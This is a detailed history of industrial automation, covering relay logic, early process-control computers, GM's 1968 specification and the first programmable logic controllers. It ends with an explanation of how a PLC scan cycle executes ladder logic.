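# Industrial automation since 1968: programmable logic controllers, SCADA and distributed control systems, and how their reception compares with that of generative AI

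## Factory and process control before the programmable controller

Industrial automation is the use of control equipment to run machines and production processes with little human intervention. Since the late 1960s, three kinds of digital system have provided most of this control. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are rugged industrial computers that run individual machines. Distributed control systems (DCSs) divide control of a whole plant, such as a refinery, among many networked controllers. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems collect data from equipment at scattered sites and send it commands from a central point. Workers, unions and governments argued for decades over what automation would do to jobs, and people now ask many of the same questions about generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request.

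The new systems replaced electrical relays in factories, pneumatic and electronic instruments in process plants, and a small number of large computers introduced from 1959. Engineers still use the vocabulary that developed around that older equipment.

### Loops and sequences

A sensor turns a physical condition, such as a temperature or the presence of a part, into a signal. An actuator, such as a motor or a valve, turns a signal into a physical action. A controller uses the sensors' signals to determine what the actuators should do. Engineers call the signals that enter and leave the controller its inputs and outputs, or I/O.

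Some controllers act without checking the result. A heater on a timer, for example, runs for ten minutes whether or not the room is warm by then. Walker (2012) calls this open-loop control in *The Programmable Logic Controller*, a doctoral thesis on the history of the device. In a closed loop, a sensor measures the result and sends the measurement back to the controller. The operator chooses a setpoint, the value at which the measured quantity should stay, and the controller subtracts the measurement from it to get an error. If a tank should be at 80 degrees and the sensor reads 76, the error is 4 degrees, so the controller opens the steam valve further and then measures again. Hamilton (1997) describes the same arrangement in *Continuous Path*, a history of process control in postwar Britain, but calls the parts sensors, comparators and effectors.

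Closed-loop control is useful because conditions change. If they didn't, operators could set a plant's valves once and leave them. Walker's example is the boiler of a coal-fired power station, which has to hold its steam pressure while the demand for steam and the quality of the coal both vary.

The boiler is a continuous process, like oil refining and much of chemical manufacture. Material flows through the plant without a break, and the task is to hold temperatures, pressures, flows and levels near their setpoints. A large plant has several hundred of these quantities. Discrete manufacturing makes countable things, such as transmissions and car bodies, and most of its control questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the part is in the clamp or the drill has reached its depth. The controller has to carry out steps in the right order and start each one only when its conditions are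 met. In an elevator, similarly, the doors must close before the car moves, and the car must be level with the floor before they open.

The two kinds of production overlap. A paper mill that cooks wood chips in batches has to fill, seal, heat and empty the vessel in sequence, and also regulate steam during the heating. But the two kinds of plant bought their equipment from different makers and employed different trades to maintain it, electricians in one and instrument mechanics in the other, and each eventually got its own kind of digital control system.

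### Relay logic

A relay is a switch operated by an electric current. It contains an electromagnet, a metal arm on a spring and one or more contacts. Current in the electromagnet's coil pulls the arm over, which opens or closes the contacts, and when the current stops the spring pulls the arm back. Walker explains that a light current in the coil can therefore switch a much heavier one in a separate circuit, so that a small push button can start a large motor. Walker also explains that relays can be combined to perform logic.

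The way the contacts are wired determines the logic. If an electrician puts two contacts in series, one after the other on the same wire, current gets through only when both are closed, which is a logical AND. Two contacts in parallel, on separate branches that rejoin, let current through when either is closed, which is an OR. For NOT, the electrician uses a contact that opens when its coil receives current. Suppose a press may close only if its guard is shut and a part is in place, and either of two buttons may start it. The electrician wires the two button contacts in parallel with each other, then wires that pair in series with the guard contact and the part contact.

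Relays can store information as well. In the usual circuit for starting a motor, the Start button sends current to a relay's coil, and one of the relay's contacts is wired in parallel with the button. Once the relay has closed, current keeps flowing through this contact after the operator lets go. A Stop button wired in series breaks the circuit, and the motor stays off until somebody presses Start again. With enough of these latching circuits and some timers, an engineer can control a long sequence of steps, such as clamping a part, advancing the drill, withdrawing it and releasing the part.

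The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-553*, a technical letter on the controls of locks and dams, says that telegraph companies were the first commercial users of relays, in the nineteenth century. It calls relay systems the workhorse of twentieth-century industry and notes that electricians knew how they worked and how to repair them. This was an advantage because factories already employed electricians who could maintain the relay panels.

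Relay control was hard to change on a large production line. Such a line might need a room full of racks holding hundreds or thousands of relays, according to GlobalSpec's *How the PLC Revolutionized Industrial Process Control*. The wiring between terminals set every rule the line followed, so changing a rule meant pulling out wires and running new ones. Car makers had to do this constantly because their models changed every year. *Speak to Your Electrical System With PLCs*, in the electrical contractors' magazine EC&M, reports that engineers sometimes scrapped whole panels and installed redesigned ones. S&S Corrugated Paper Machinery later used programmable controllers instead of relay panels in a new line of box-making machines. This cut the time needed to switch between box types from hours to 15 minutes, according to Electronic Servicing & Technology's *Programmable controller applications*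 (1980), though that is a trade magazine's success story and probably a favorable case.

Faults were slow to find for much the same reason. If ten contacts in series had to close before a machine would move, a single open contact stopped it. The machine looked the same whichever contact was open, and whether that contact had worn out or a guard really was open. The electrician had to follow the wiring diagram and test one point after another with a meter.

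Relays were also mechanical, which limited their speed. Electronic Servicing & Technology reported that a Coca-Cola packaging line in Houston got 25 percent more out of its existing equipment after switching to programmable control, which ran a sequence too fast for relays.

### One controller for each loop

Process plants used a different technology, pneumatic controllers that ran on compressed air. *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002) recounts that by 1950 the big instrument companies, including Foxboro, Taylor Instruments and Leeds & Northrup, all sold them. In a typical design, air pressure in a thin tube represented the measurement and another pressure represented the setpoint. The two pushed against each other through bellows, and the difference moved a small flap in front of an air nozzle. This changed the pressure in another tube, which opened or closed a valve. Each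 controller served one loop and by 1950 could already apply PID control, a rule that takes account of an error's size, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

Pneumatic controllers were bulky and required skilled mechanics to build and maintain. New firms began to offer electronic versions, which were smaller and responded faster, but the process industries distrusted them because vacuum tubes failed and electrical equipment could start a fire in a plant full of hydrocarbons. The established makers spent the 1950s making their pneumatic controllers smaller, with fewer moving parts, while developing electronic models of their own. *Three decades of DCS technology* (McMahon, 2005) puts the pneumatic and electronic analog eras at 15 to 20 years each.

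A controller mounted on a local panel beside its equipment is easy to install, but an operator has to walk to it. Once tubes and wires could carry the signals some distance, companies moved the controllers into central control rooms, where a few operators could see the whole process. Standard Oil of Ohio's refinery at Toledo had a central control house with a curved instrument panel 96 feet long. *Direct digital control at the threshold* (Kloch and Schoeffler, 1964) included a photograph of it as an example of the massive installations that computers would do away with. Even in these central rooms, control was still divided among separate devices, one behind each dial.

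### Computers in the control room

Instrument companies first adopted digital equipment to record data. The first industrial computer installation, at a Louisiana power plant in September 1958, only monitored the plant. Bennett dates computer control in industry from March 1959, when an RW-300 went on line at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Its maker, Ramo-Wooldridge, was an engineering firm that had worked on the American ballistic missile program and wanted civilian customers. The machine took in 103 measurements from a catalytic polymerization unit. Five of its 14 control outputs operated the reactor feed valves directly, and the other nine adjusted the setpoints of ordinary analog controllers, which still handled moment-to-moment control.

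This second arrangement, supervisory control, was the normal one at the time. Phister (1959), the manufacturer's director of engineering, explained the reasoning in *How To Plan Computer Control*. The computer held equations that described the process and its profit. At intervals of two minutes to an hour, it read the instruments, solved the equations for the most profitable setpoints within the plant's limits, and passed them to the pneumatic controllers. The controllers smoothed out rapid fluctuations and could keep running on their own if the computer failed. Phister expected operators to take over about every two months, and warned that they would need regular training because they would do so rarely.

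Monsanto used a computer to adjust gas flow at its ammonia plant in Luling, Louisiana. The gas compressors limited the plant's output, and their capacity varied with the weather. According to Laspe's *On Stream Computers*, written in 1963, human operators made the larger corrections to throughput only several times a shift at best. The computer calculated how much gas the compressors could take and reset the flow controllers every eight minutes. Monsanto did not disclose the financial results, so the published evidence of a gain is qualitative. The logs show steadier temperatures and gas compositions.

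In direct digital control, the computer replaced the analog controllers altogether. In the cycle Kloch and Schoeffler describe, a scanner connects the sensors to the computer one at a time, and a converter turns each signal into a number. If the number is outside its permitted limits, the computer sounds an alarm and hands the loop to the operator. Otherwise it subtracts the number from the setpoint to get the error, calculates a correction from this error and the previous one, sends the correction to the actuator and moves on to the next loop. One computer could control hundreds of loops this way because a flow needed sampling only once a second, a pressure every five seconds and a temperature every ten.

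Monsanto tried this in March 1962 on a distillation column with ten loops, almost certainly at its ethylene plant in Texas City, Texas. Kloch and Schoeffler gave that location two years later, and Bennett found the same. McMahon puts the trial at Luling, and the Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* puts it at an ethylene plant in Louisiana. Luling's computer was the supervisory one, but the mix-up is understandable because Monsanto was a pioneer of both methods. All ten loops responded at least as well as they had under analog controllers, and most responded faster and more smoothly, but the trial lasted only three months. The first long-running system was at Imperial Chemical Industries' soda ash plant in Fleetwood, England, where a Ferranti computer ran 98 loops for three years from November 1962.

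Direct digital control was attractive because engineers could modify the control scheme by changing code, whereas an analog system needed rewiring, and because each additional loop cost little. Kloch and Schoeffler reported an estimated saving of $500 to $1,000 per loop on a 200-loop system.

### The price, and the risk of a single machine

But the computers were expensive. In 1959 Phister put the cost of a supervisory system at $200,000 to $300,000 and offered the rule of thumb that the value a process added to its raw materials each year, multiplied by the best improvement one could expect, should be at least half the cost of the system. For a $300,000 system and a 5 percent improvement, the process would have to add at least $3 million a year. By the mid-1960s companies were budgeting about half a million dollars for an IBM 1800, a process-control computer, or its General Electric rival,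 the GE PAC 4000. Control Engineering's *How Programmable Logic Controllers Emerged from Industry Needs* says that about half of this money went to hardware and half to programming and debugging.

The software cost so much because someone had to write equations for the process before anyone could program them. Kloch and Schoeffler observed that the processes with the most to gain were also the most complex and the least understood. The detailed study that Phister recommended before installation usually occupied two to six engineers full time for four to eight months. Sales still grew, with Laspe citing a count of 159 control computers sold by May 1962 and Bennett reporting more than 1,000 in industrial use by 1965.

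Reliability was the harder problem. A broken analog controller lost the plant one loop, but if a computer in direct control of 200 loops broke, the plant lost all of them at once, and the whole process might shut down after making bad product. Because the computer was a single point of failure, prospective customers, including Monsanto and DuPont, asked for 99.95 percent availability, or about four hours of downtime a year. Kloch and Schoeffler judged that existing computers would have to become ten times more reliable to reach that target. The IBM computer in the American air defense system already met it, but that machine had duplicate halves, weighed 300 tons and cost $30 million.

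Industry's cheaper protection against computer failure was to keep the old equipment. Many early systems had analog controllers in reserve for the critical loops, with a device that switched over to them if the computer failed to update its output in time. Bennett notes that instrument makers promoted this strongly because it protected their sales. It also reduced the saving that was supposed to justify the computer, because the customer paid for both. Kloch and Schoeffler briefly mentioned another option, dividing a large plant among five or ten small computers, but in 1964 that was too expensive to be practical with ordinary electronics.

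In the memoir *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?*, Richardson (2011), an engineer at International Paper, remembers being "a bit spooked" by a control room where an IBM 1800 computer controlled the process and the knobs on the analog controllers turned by themselves. The company's IBM 1800 computers made some useful improvements, but operators often ran the processes by hand, and the computers ended up doing little more than gathering data.

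The company then tried direct digital control with the SPC-12, a minicomputer designed for offices and laboratories. Vibration in the mills shook its circuit boards loose, and chemicals in the air corroded its connections. When the one at Panama City, Florida, failed, an engineer drove four hours from Mobile with a carload of spare parts and reloaded the program from paper tape, sometimes more than once, while the mill put on an extra operator. Every mill with an SPC-12 kept its manual or analog back-up. In the 1970s the group moved to the ROLM 1602, a much more expensive computer built to military specifications, which withstood the conditions in the mills. The first ROLMs handled only the continuous loops, while the logic for starting and stopping motors stayed in separate hard wiring and relays.

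## How General Motors' 1968 specification led to the first programmable controllers

Relays, which the new computers at International Paper had left in place, were the main problem at General Motors' Hydra-matic division in Ypsilanti, Michigan. Hydra-matic made about two million automatic transmissions a year in the late 1960s, on long lines that carried each part from one cutting machine to the next. *The Dawn of the Programmable Logic Controller (PLC)* (Ball, 2015) describes a 420-foot line with 58 work stations and 329 cutting tools that turned raw castings into transmission cases. Cabinets of relays and timers stood alongside such lines, usually one for each machine. The relays gave off heat, their contacts bounced, and short circuits stopped production. By one estimate, a stopped line cost $1,600 a minute, when a new car sold for about $5,000.

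The division already had computers. Two IBM 1800s monitored test stands and an assembly line, and a Varian minicomputer ran a machine that assembled clutches. Management credited them with reducing rejects and scrap. But they were far too expensive to put on every machine, so the relay panels stayed. Hydra-matic's engineers wanted a small, simple device to replace the relays.

### Three projects at once

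Two other companies were working on the same idea, and Ball found that none of the three knew about the others at first.

Richard "Dick" Morley and George Schwenk founded Bedford Associates, a small engineering firm in Massachusetts, in 1964. It built minicomputer controls for New England's machine tool makers. The projects were much alike, yet each took about six months to program and debug. On January 1, 1968, Morley was hung over and two weeks late with another proposal. He instead wrote a 12-page memo describing a controller that would work for every job. Morley wanted rugged hardware, signals from the machine that went straight into memory, and no interrupts, the signals that make a computer drop one task to attend to another (Dunn, 2009, *The father of invention*). The choice of programming language came a few months later.

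According to Ball, Bedford had a prototype, nicknamed Stupid, running by March and demonstrated it in April at Landis, a machine tool maker in Pennsylvania. Morley, however, wrote in *The PLC adventure Part 1* (2006) that the team started work in the fall of 1968. He may have been thinking of the production model, because the partners set up a separate manufacturing company, Modicon, that October. Ball's date fits better with what Bedford's sales manager did in May, but it also relies on what people remembered decades later.

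Struthers-Dunn made relays and had taught many engineers how to use them through its *Relay Engineering Guide*. In 1967 its systems division in Bettendorf, Iowa, hired the engineer Pete Bartlett, who began designing what he called an industrial logic computer. Two colleagues followed him from his old employer, Eagle Signal, whose parent company took legal action over trade secrets. The case halted development for about a year. Meanwhile, an engineering firm that had been talking to Bartlett about a production line for Ford went to another supplier. Struthers-Dunn showed a prototype in 1970, tried it at a Ford stamping plant in 1971 and made its first sales in 1972.

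At Hydra-matic, Jim Bevier sketched the input and output circuits of a standard controller in March 1968. In April, Dave Emmett, who ran the group responsible for the relay circuits, proposed that the division buy one. Bill Stone, who supervised the division's machine and gear development, endorsed the proposal, and in May he described the "standard machine controller" at Westinghouse's annual machine tool forum in Philadelphia. Bedford's sales manager, Lee Rosseau, was in the audience and, according to Ball, mumbled that his company already had one. Dunn, however, reports that Morley and his team knew nothing of Stone's paper and that GM contacted them. Both accounts could be true if Rosseau kept the news to himself for a while, which seems unlikely in such a small firm.

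In either case, GM changed Bedford's plans. The firm had been selling engineering services to machine tool builders, but the partners decided to manufacture controllers after Rosseau visited Detroit and saw how many relay panels the car makers had.

### The specification

Hydra-matic issued its request for proposals in June 1968, with only four pages of design specifications. The main requirements were:

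- 32 inputs, expandable to 256, and 16 outputs, expandable to 128
- inputs that accepted 120-volt signals, and at least sixteen outputs that could switch 4 amps at that voltage
- 1K of memory (1,024 words of at least eight bits each), expandable to 4K
- eight timers that could run at once, each adjustable from 0.1 to 10 seconds
- a stored program that would survive a power failure of up to 12 hours

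The controller also had to be modular, use solid-state components, show the status of its inputs and outputs, work near high voltages and vibration, and be easy to program and reprogram.

The memory GM required was tiny even by the standards of the time, because the controller only had to store the kind of rules relays could express. Morley had planned for even less. Automation Primer's *Birth of the Programmable Controller* quotes him as saying that the original machine had 125 words, about an eighth of GM's minimum. He had also assumed that the controller could be slow, but it turned out to be much slower than the relays it was meant to replace, and it ran out of memory immediately. Bedford expanded the memory to 1K and then to 4K.

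GM first sent the document to four companies: Allen-Bradley, a large maker of relays and motor controls; Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the leading minicomputer company; Century Detroit; and Information Instruments, known as 3-I, a longtime Hydra-matic contractor. Cutler-Hammer, Cincinnati Milling Machine and Bedford got copies later. Only DEC, 3-I and Bedford delivered anything.

### Three machines on trial

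| Machine | Delivered | Job at Hydra-matic | Program written in | How to change the program | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEC PDP-14 | June 1969 | Gear grinder | Boolean equations | Send the new program to DEC and wait about a week for a new memory board | Replaced in 1971 |
| 3-I PDQ-II | Summer 1969 | Part of an assembly machine | Boolean equations | Punch a paper tape using a minicomputer, then load it with a special device | Replaced in 1971 |
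| Modicon 084 | November 1969 | Gear grinder | Ladder diagrams | Plug in a panel and key in the change | In use for more than ten years |

These dates come from Ball. DEC's *DIGITAL Computing Timeline* gives March 1969 for the PDP-14's delivery, perhaps because the company counted from a different shipment, but the PDP-14 is the first of the three by either date.

DEC's week-long wait resulted from how it met the requirement about power failures. The PDP-14 stored its program in woven memory, in which the path of a wire through a set of magnetic cores permanently fixed each bit. This kept power cuts and electrical interference from altering the program, but it also kept customers from changing it. Walker explains that nobody yet made read-only memory that users could reprogram, and that DEC thought the risk of losing a program from ordinary rewritable memory was too dangerous. Modicon accepted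 that risk and used rewritable core memory, which holds its contents without power. Morley's team tested whether the program survived when they slowly lowered the supply voltage to zero and then raised it above normal.

Stone returned to the Westinghouse forum in May 1970 with results. With relays, Hydra-matic had averaged 26 control failures a month for every 100 machine inputs. He projected 8 with the new controller, and said that electrical maintenance had fallen from 26 hours a month to 13 for the same number of inputs. The figures came almost entirely from the PDP-14, which had been running for less than a year, and Stone had endorsed the project at the start. Even so, the projected two-thirds drop in failures is large, and GM still replaced the PDP-14 the following year. GM must have preferred the 084 for some reason other than its being more reliable than relays.

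Toughness may have been part of it. The 084 had no fans and took in no outside air, which kept dust and oil mist away from the electronics. Aluminum sheets between the circuit boards carried heat to fins on the case. Modicon tested its controllers by striking them with sparks from a Tesla coil while they ran. In Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *Christening the controller*, Morley says that an engineer at Landis wrapped a running 084 in live welding cable and poured a Coke over it in front of Ken Olsen, DEC's president, who soon canceled the PDP-14. But DEC didn't give up that quickly. It was still advertising the machine in a 1972 sales brochure, *The PDP-14 Programmable Controller*, and it promoted another industrial controller in a 1974 publicity photograph, *INDUSTRIAL-14 controller and H762 power supply*.

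### Why electricians preferred ladder diagrams

Boolean algebra is a notation for logic in which a multiplication sign stands for AND and a plus sign for OR. As a Boolean equation, the rule for closing the press in the earlier relay example is:

PRESS = (BUTTON 1 + BUTTON 2) × GUARD × PART

In ladder logic, the engineer draws the same rule as a circuit. Two vertical lines represent the two sides of the electrical supply, and each rule is a horizontal rung between them. On the rung for this rule, the two buttons are contacts on parallel branches, followed by the guard contact, the part contact and, at the far end, the coil that closes the press. The drawing is almost identical to the relay panel's wiring diagram.

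The two notations are logically equivalent, but they were familiar to different people. Computer engineers were comfortable with equations. Plant electricians had never needed them, and a plus sign that meant "or" was confusing enough that, as Walker notes, one inventor in the 1970s explained it in a patent. Electricians read relay diagrams every day, however, and could copy an existing diagram into the 084 one line at a time. *Digital computer-industrial controller system and apparatus* (Fletcher and Rosseau, 1972), Modicon's first patent, describes the panel they used. A numbered dial selected the line, buttons selected the position on it and the type of element to put there, such as an open or closed contact, and another dial gave the number of the input or relay that operated the contact. According to the patent, an ordinary engineer with no programming experience could do this, though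 the dials were stiff enough to leave calluses. Modicon also ran a telephone service through which its staff could examine a customer's controller and reload a lost program.

Bedford chose ladder logic after showing its prototype to machine builders and hearing their reactions. Ladder logic was probably not among GM's own criteria, although Automation Primer lists it there. Two of the three machines used Boolean equations, yet Hydra-matic's management said that all three met the specification.

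Hydra-matic's engineers disagreed about which controller was better. NSCC's *Introduction to PLCs*, a college textbook, reprints an account by Randall Brodzik, who later worked for Emmett. A second group at the division, the Computer Group, had hired 3-I to control the clutch assembly machine and favored the PDQ-II. Its Boolean equations could be as long and complicated as the engineer liked, while the 084 allowed only four elements on a line. The 3-I system had also handled the clutch line very well. Emmett's group thought the extra power was a drawback. It believed that plants would adopt the new technology only if it imitated what they already had, and that familiar diagrams would keep down the cost of training and support.

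Emmett's group won, but GM's choice is limited evidence for the language, because the 084 was also the easiest of the three to reprogram and the only one in a hardened case. The competitors' next products are better evidence. Allen-Bradley's next controller, designed in 1971, used ladder diagrams. DEC's 1972 brochure, *CRT 14 Control Relay Translator*, advertised a way to program the PDP-14 from a ladder diagram on a screen or teletype keyboard. Control Engineering says DEC never improved its difficult programming scheme, but the brochure shows that it did, about three years after the first delivery.

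The preference for ladder logic was strongest in the United States. Toshiba's early controller used the symbols of electronic logic gates, Mitsubishi proposed flow charts or Boolean algebra, and Siemens sold its first controllers with a language of written statements. NSCC quotes a history of Siemens in which Arnold Zankl attributes the difference to German workers' better training. This explanation flatters the company's home market, and Siemens later added ladder logic as a second language. Still, the differences between countries suggest that ladder logic succeeded because it suited factories where maintenance workers had learned their trade on relays, and not simply because it was the best notation.

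### Was the first PLC built for GM in 1968?

Many short histories date the first programmable controller to 1968. That year is right for the idea, the specification and probably the first prototype. Morley wrote his memo in January, Bedford was demonstrating a working machine by April if Ball is correct, and GM issued its requirements in June, but no controller reached GM until 1969.

It is also only partly right to say that the first controllers were built "for GM". DEC and 3-I built theirs for GM's Hydra-matic division, but Morley had machine tool makers in mind. His 084, usually considered the first PLC, was the last of the three machines to arrive at the plant.

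Walker's dates also contradict Control Engineering's claim that Morley's patent predates all others. DEC applied on January 7, 1969, Fletcher and Rosseau applied on Modicon's behalf that December, and Morley's application followed in July 1970. DEC later abandoned its original American application and replaced it with another, for reasons Walker could not establish. Walker nevertheless regards the Fletcher and Rosseau patent as the first to describe the features that engineers now recognize as a PLC, and 72 later patents cite it.

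Other people have claims as well. RedViking's *Inside the Competition for the First PLC* credits Emmett with helping to envision and define the device, though he founded RedViking. The trade magazine Computer & Automation says that Odo Struger and Morley invented the PLC in 1968. Struger, an engineer at Allen-Bradley, has a poor claim to the first PLC because nothing in the dated record puts him at the start. Allen-Bradley got the GM specification in 1968 but offered no machine of its own. It entered the business by buying a quarter of 3-I and then, in late 1969, the rest. Struger and his colleague Ernst Dummermuth began work in 1971 on the controller that Allen-Bradley introduced in 1974 under the name "programmable logic controller." Walker considers Dummermuth's patent for it the basis of the modern PLC. Struger therefore has a good claim to a share in the second generation of controllers.

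Morley calls himself the father of the PLC but refuses to be called its inventor. He told Dunn that 50 people invented it, each inventing half. In an interview with Marshall (2003), he said that inventions make themselves and that inventors are "merely the closest bystanders." His modesty fits the evidence. Integrated circuits had made it possible to build a small, cheap controller to replace unpopular relay panels, and three groups saw the opportunity within about a year. The competitors also depended on each other. Modicon's patent describes a controller built around DEC's PDP-8/L minicomputer, and Morley recalled that DEC invested $200,000 in Modicon after a half-hour presentation. Bedford's team deserves the most credit for the PLC's form, since other makers copied its combination of rugged hardware and ladder logic. GM's engineers defined the job and provided the market, and DEC was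 first to put a controller to work in the plant.

### The word "computer"

The people selling these devices avoided calling them computers. Plant managers knew that a minicomputer installation typically cost $200,000 and took months to get working, and Control Engineering says it was the last thing most of them wanted. At Bedford, Morley erased the word from blackboards and threw away any paper that contained it. The name Modicon came from "modular digital controller." DEC was almost as cautious, although its whole business was computers. Its *Digital PDP-14 Programmable Controller Product Summary* says that the machine "resembles a computer" before turning to the differences, and its *PDP 14 Product Summary* (1972) says that DEC designed it for control engineers, not computer programmers.

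Modicon used the word "computer" more openly in its patents. Fletcher and Rosseau described a small general-purpose digital computer with a permanent program that imitated relays, timers and counters. Fletcher, Greenberg and Morley (1973) titled theirs *Digital computer*. When a competitor later challenged Modicon's claim that Morley was the father of the PLC, its lawyers couldn't find an early PLC patent in his name because his patent was also titled "Digital Computer."

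The sales language was partly true, however. Customers could not access the permanent program or write their own software. They could only fill in a ladder diagram, so for them the machine was what Morley called a box of relays. This restriction removed most of what had made computers hard to use in a factory. Morley, who was selling the controllers, said that a job that took six months with a computer took six days with a programmable controller. His figure comes from one machine tool project and compares the controller with minicomputers, not relay panels.

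For about a decade the usual name was "programmable controller," or PC. Then "PC" came to mean "personal computer," and the industry settled on PLC, a term that Allen-Bradley had registered but let everyone use. Matsushita, the Japanese company now called Panasonic, had used the full name, "programmable logic controller," before Allen-Bradley did. Walker found it as the title of a patent application that Matsushita filed in March 1971, two years before Dummermuth's.

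### Prices, sales and makers

The first controllers cost $3,500 to $7,000, according to Control Engineering, so even a modest production line could justify one. NSCC puts the price of an early PLC with its inputs and outputs at $50,000 or more. The lower figure may be for a basic unit and the higher one for a large installation with hundreds of connections. NSCC adds that many customers kept relays for their most critical circuits until they trusted the electronics, much as process plants had kept analog controllers as backups for their computers.

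GM bought $1 million worth of controllers from Modicon, and General Electric bought another $1 million worth to sell under its own name. Seven companies exhibited at the 1970 Machine Tool Show. General Electric showed the 084, Square D DEC's machines and Allen-Bradley the PDQ-II, so there were only about five distinct designs among the seven exhibitors. By 1972 a dozen suppliers offered some 20 models, and Control Engineering's publisher, Byron Ledgerwood, estimated that factories had installed 2,000 units. Process-control computers had taken about six years to pass 1,000 installations.

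At the early prices, 2,000 controllers would have brought in $7 million to $14 million in total. Annual sales then reached about $80 million, in 1978 according to NSCC and in 1980 according to Automation Primer. Control Engineering says they passed $1 billion a little more than a decade after the PLC's debut, which would be the early 1980s, while Automation Primer gives 1988. The later date fits the $80 million figures better, though it still implies that sales grew by an average of more than a third a year from 1980.

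Modicon led the American market at first. Its 184 controller, which replaced the 084 in 1973, corrected many of the original's faults. Gould, a battery manufacturer turned conglomerate, bought Modicon in 1977 and sold it to the German firm AEG around the end of the 1980s. Allen-Bradley, which Rockwell acquired in the mid-1980s, was the dominant American brand by the 1990s. General Electric and Square D stopped relabeling other companies' machines and developed their own.

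By 1975 Control Engineering listed 11 European and seven Japanese makers of programmable controllers. The European makers included Ferranti, whose computer had run the soda ash plant at Fleetwood, and Siemens, which became the most important of them. Siemens had introduced its first stored-program controller in 1973, and its Simatic S5 of 1979 became common in European factories during the 1980s. The leading Japanese makers were Mitsubishi and Omron, which entered the American market in the 1980s as car makers there installed more PLCs. Another Japanese company, Koyo, was less visible because it built controllers that Texas Instruments, General Electric and Siemens sold as their own.

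## How a programmable logic controller executes its program

A ladder diagram represents a circuit in which all the relays work at once, but a programmable controller's single processor works through the rungs one at a time and then starts again at the top. One pass usually takes 1 to 10 milliseconds (ms), so most machines behave as though relays still ran them. A machine behaves differently from one run by relays when a signal is very short or an engineer puts two rungs in the wrong order.

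### The hardware

A PLC consists of a processor, memory, a power supply, and input and output circuits. The smallest models hold all of these in one case. In larger ones, each part is a separate module that plugs into a rack, so a plant can add inputs or replace a broken module without buying a new controller. In its 1968 specification, GM had asked for 1K words of program memory. By the mid-1990s, PLCs ranged from units with 32 connections and 2K words to racks with about 8,000 connections and 4 million words.

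The power supply turns mains electricity into the low-voltage direct current the electronics need. The memory holds the program and its data, including one bit for each on/off input and output. An engineer writes the program on a personal computer and loads it into the controller. According to a textbook chapter on ibiblio, an online library, the engineer can then unplug the computer, because the controller runs the program on its own.

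The processor works at a few volts, while the signals from the machine are often 24 or 120 volts, so the input circuits isolate the processor electrically. The incoming current lights a small LED inside the controller, and a light-sensitive transistor facing it passes the signal on with no electrical connection between them. An Omron manual on ManualsOnline specifies that a 24-volt input turns on at 14.4 volts or more and off at 5 volts or less, so moderate electrical noise on the wire doesn't switch it.

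Each output bit operates a transistor, a triac (a solid-state switch for alternating current) or a small relay. ABB's *Onboard IO Technical data digital relay outputs* gives a limit of 2 amps per output, which is enough for a lamp or a valve but not for a large motor. For a motor, the output powers the coil of a contactor, a heavy-duty relay that switches the motor's own supply.

Other modules handle quantities that vary continuously. An analog input might convert a signal of 0 to 10 volts into a whole number from 0 to 32,767, which the program then scales to degrees or liters per minute.

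### The scan cycle

The controller repeats the same four steps for as long as it runs:

1. It copies the state of every input into an area of memory, the input image.
2. It solves the rungs from top to bottom, using the values in memory, and stores the results in an output image.
3. It copies the output image to the output circuits.
4. It exchanges data with operator screens, other controllers and the engineer's computer, and checks itself for faults.

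The input image ensures that every rung uses the same input values during a scan. If the processor read the wire at each rung instead, and a guard opened halfway through the scan, rung 3 could treat the guard as shut and rung 90 could treat it as open. With the image, both rungs treat it as shut, and the controller doesn't respond to the open guard until the next scan. Some controllers let an urgent rung bypass the image and read an input directly.

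Manufacturers differ on the details. Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), a manual for the S7-1500 controller, lists the first three steps in the order above. The later German edition, *Zyklus- und Reaktionszeiten* (2023), starts the cycle by writing the outputs, then reads the inputs and runs the program. Since the cycle repeats, this is the same loop with a different starting point. The starting point matters only when an engineer sets a minimum cycle time, because the controller then waits between running the program and writing the outputs. This delays the outputs slightly but makes their timing more regular.

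Most of a scan consists of very quick operations. On the smallest S7-1500 in the 2014 manual, a simple on/off operation took 60 nanoseconds, so 10,000 of them would take 0.6 ms. Copying 256 inputs, the most that GM had wanted, would take about 0.18 ms on that model. The largest model took one nanosecond per on/off operation.

Scans of the same program vary in length because the program may take different branches and other tasks may interrupt it. In a Siemens example, the cycle time ranges from 7 to 12 ms. Communication can have a larger effect. The S7-1500 interrupts the program to handle communication instead of waiting until the end of the scan, and by default this can use up to half the processor's time. A program that needs 10 ms by itself can then take 20 ms. If the engineer lowers the limit to 20 percent, the longest scan falls to 12.5 ms, but messages may take longer to get through.

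A watchdog timer limits how long a scan may last. On the S7-1500, the limit is 150 ms by default. If a scan exceeds the limit, the controller runs the engineer's error routine, or stops the program if there isn't one. A second overrun in the same cycle stops the program even if there is an error routine.

### Starting and stopping a motor

The relay circuit for starting a motor becomes a single rung, with this rule:

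Motor = (Start OR Motor) AND StopOK

Start is 1 while somebody presses the Start button. StopOK is 1 as long as nobody is pressing the Stop button and its wiring is intact. Motor is the output that powers the contactor. On the right, it is the value stored by the previous scan, and on the left, it is the new value. The output therefore comes on when somebody presses Start, stays on after they release the button because Motor was already 1, and goes off when StopOK becomes 0.

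The table shows the rung in six scans of 10 ms each. The operator holds each button down for a fifth of a second.

| Scan | Event | Start | StopOK | Old Motor | New Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Operator presses Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Start is still down | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | Operator releases Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | Operator presses Stop | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
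| 1,020 | Operator releases Stop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In scan 22, the old value of Motor replaces the extra relay contact that used to hold the circuit closed. A relay has a limited number of contacts, but a program can use the same bit any number of times. ibiblio gives the example of a lamp that lights when an operator presses any two of three buttons. Relay logic needs three relays with two contacts each to do this, while the PLC needs only the three inputs.

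The position of the brackets determines what happens when somebody presses Start and Stop together. Under the rule above, the motor stops because StopOK is 0. If the engineer wrote Start OR (Motor AND StopOK), the motor would run while Start was held down, even with Stop pressed. The two versions behave identically when the operator presses one button at a time, so a quick test wouldn't reveal the mistake.

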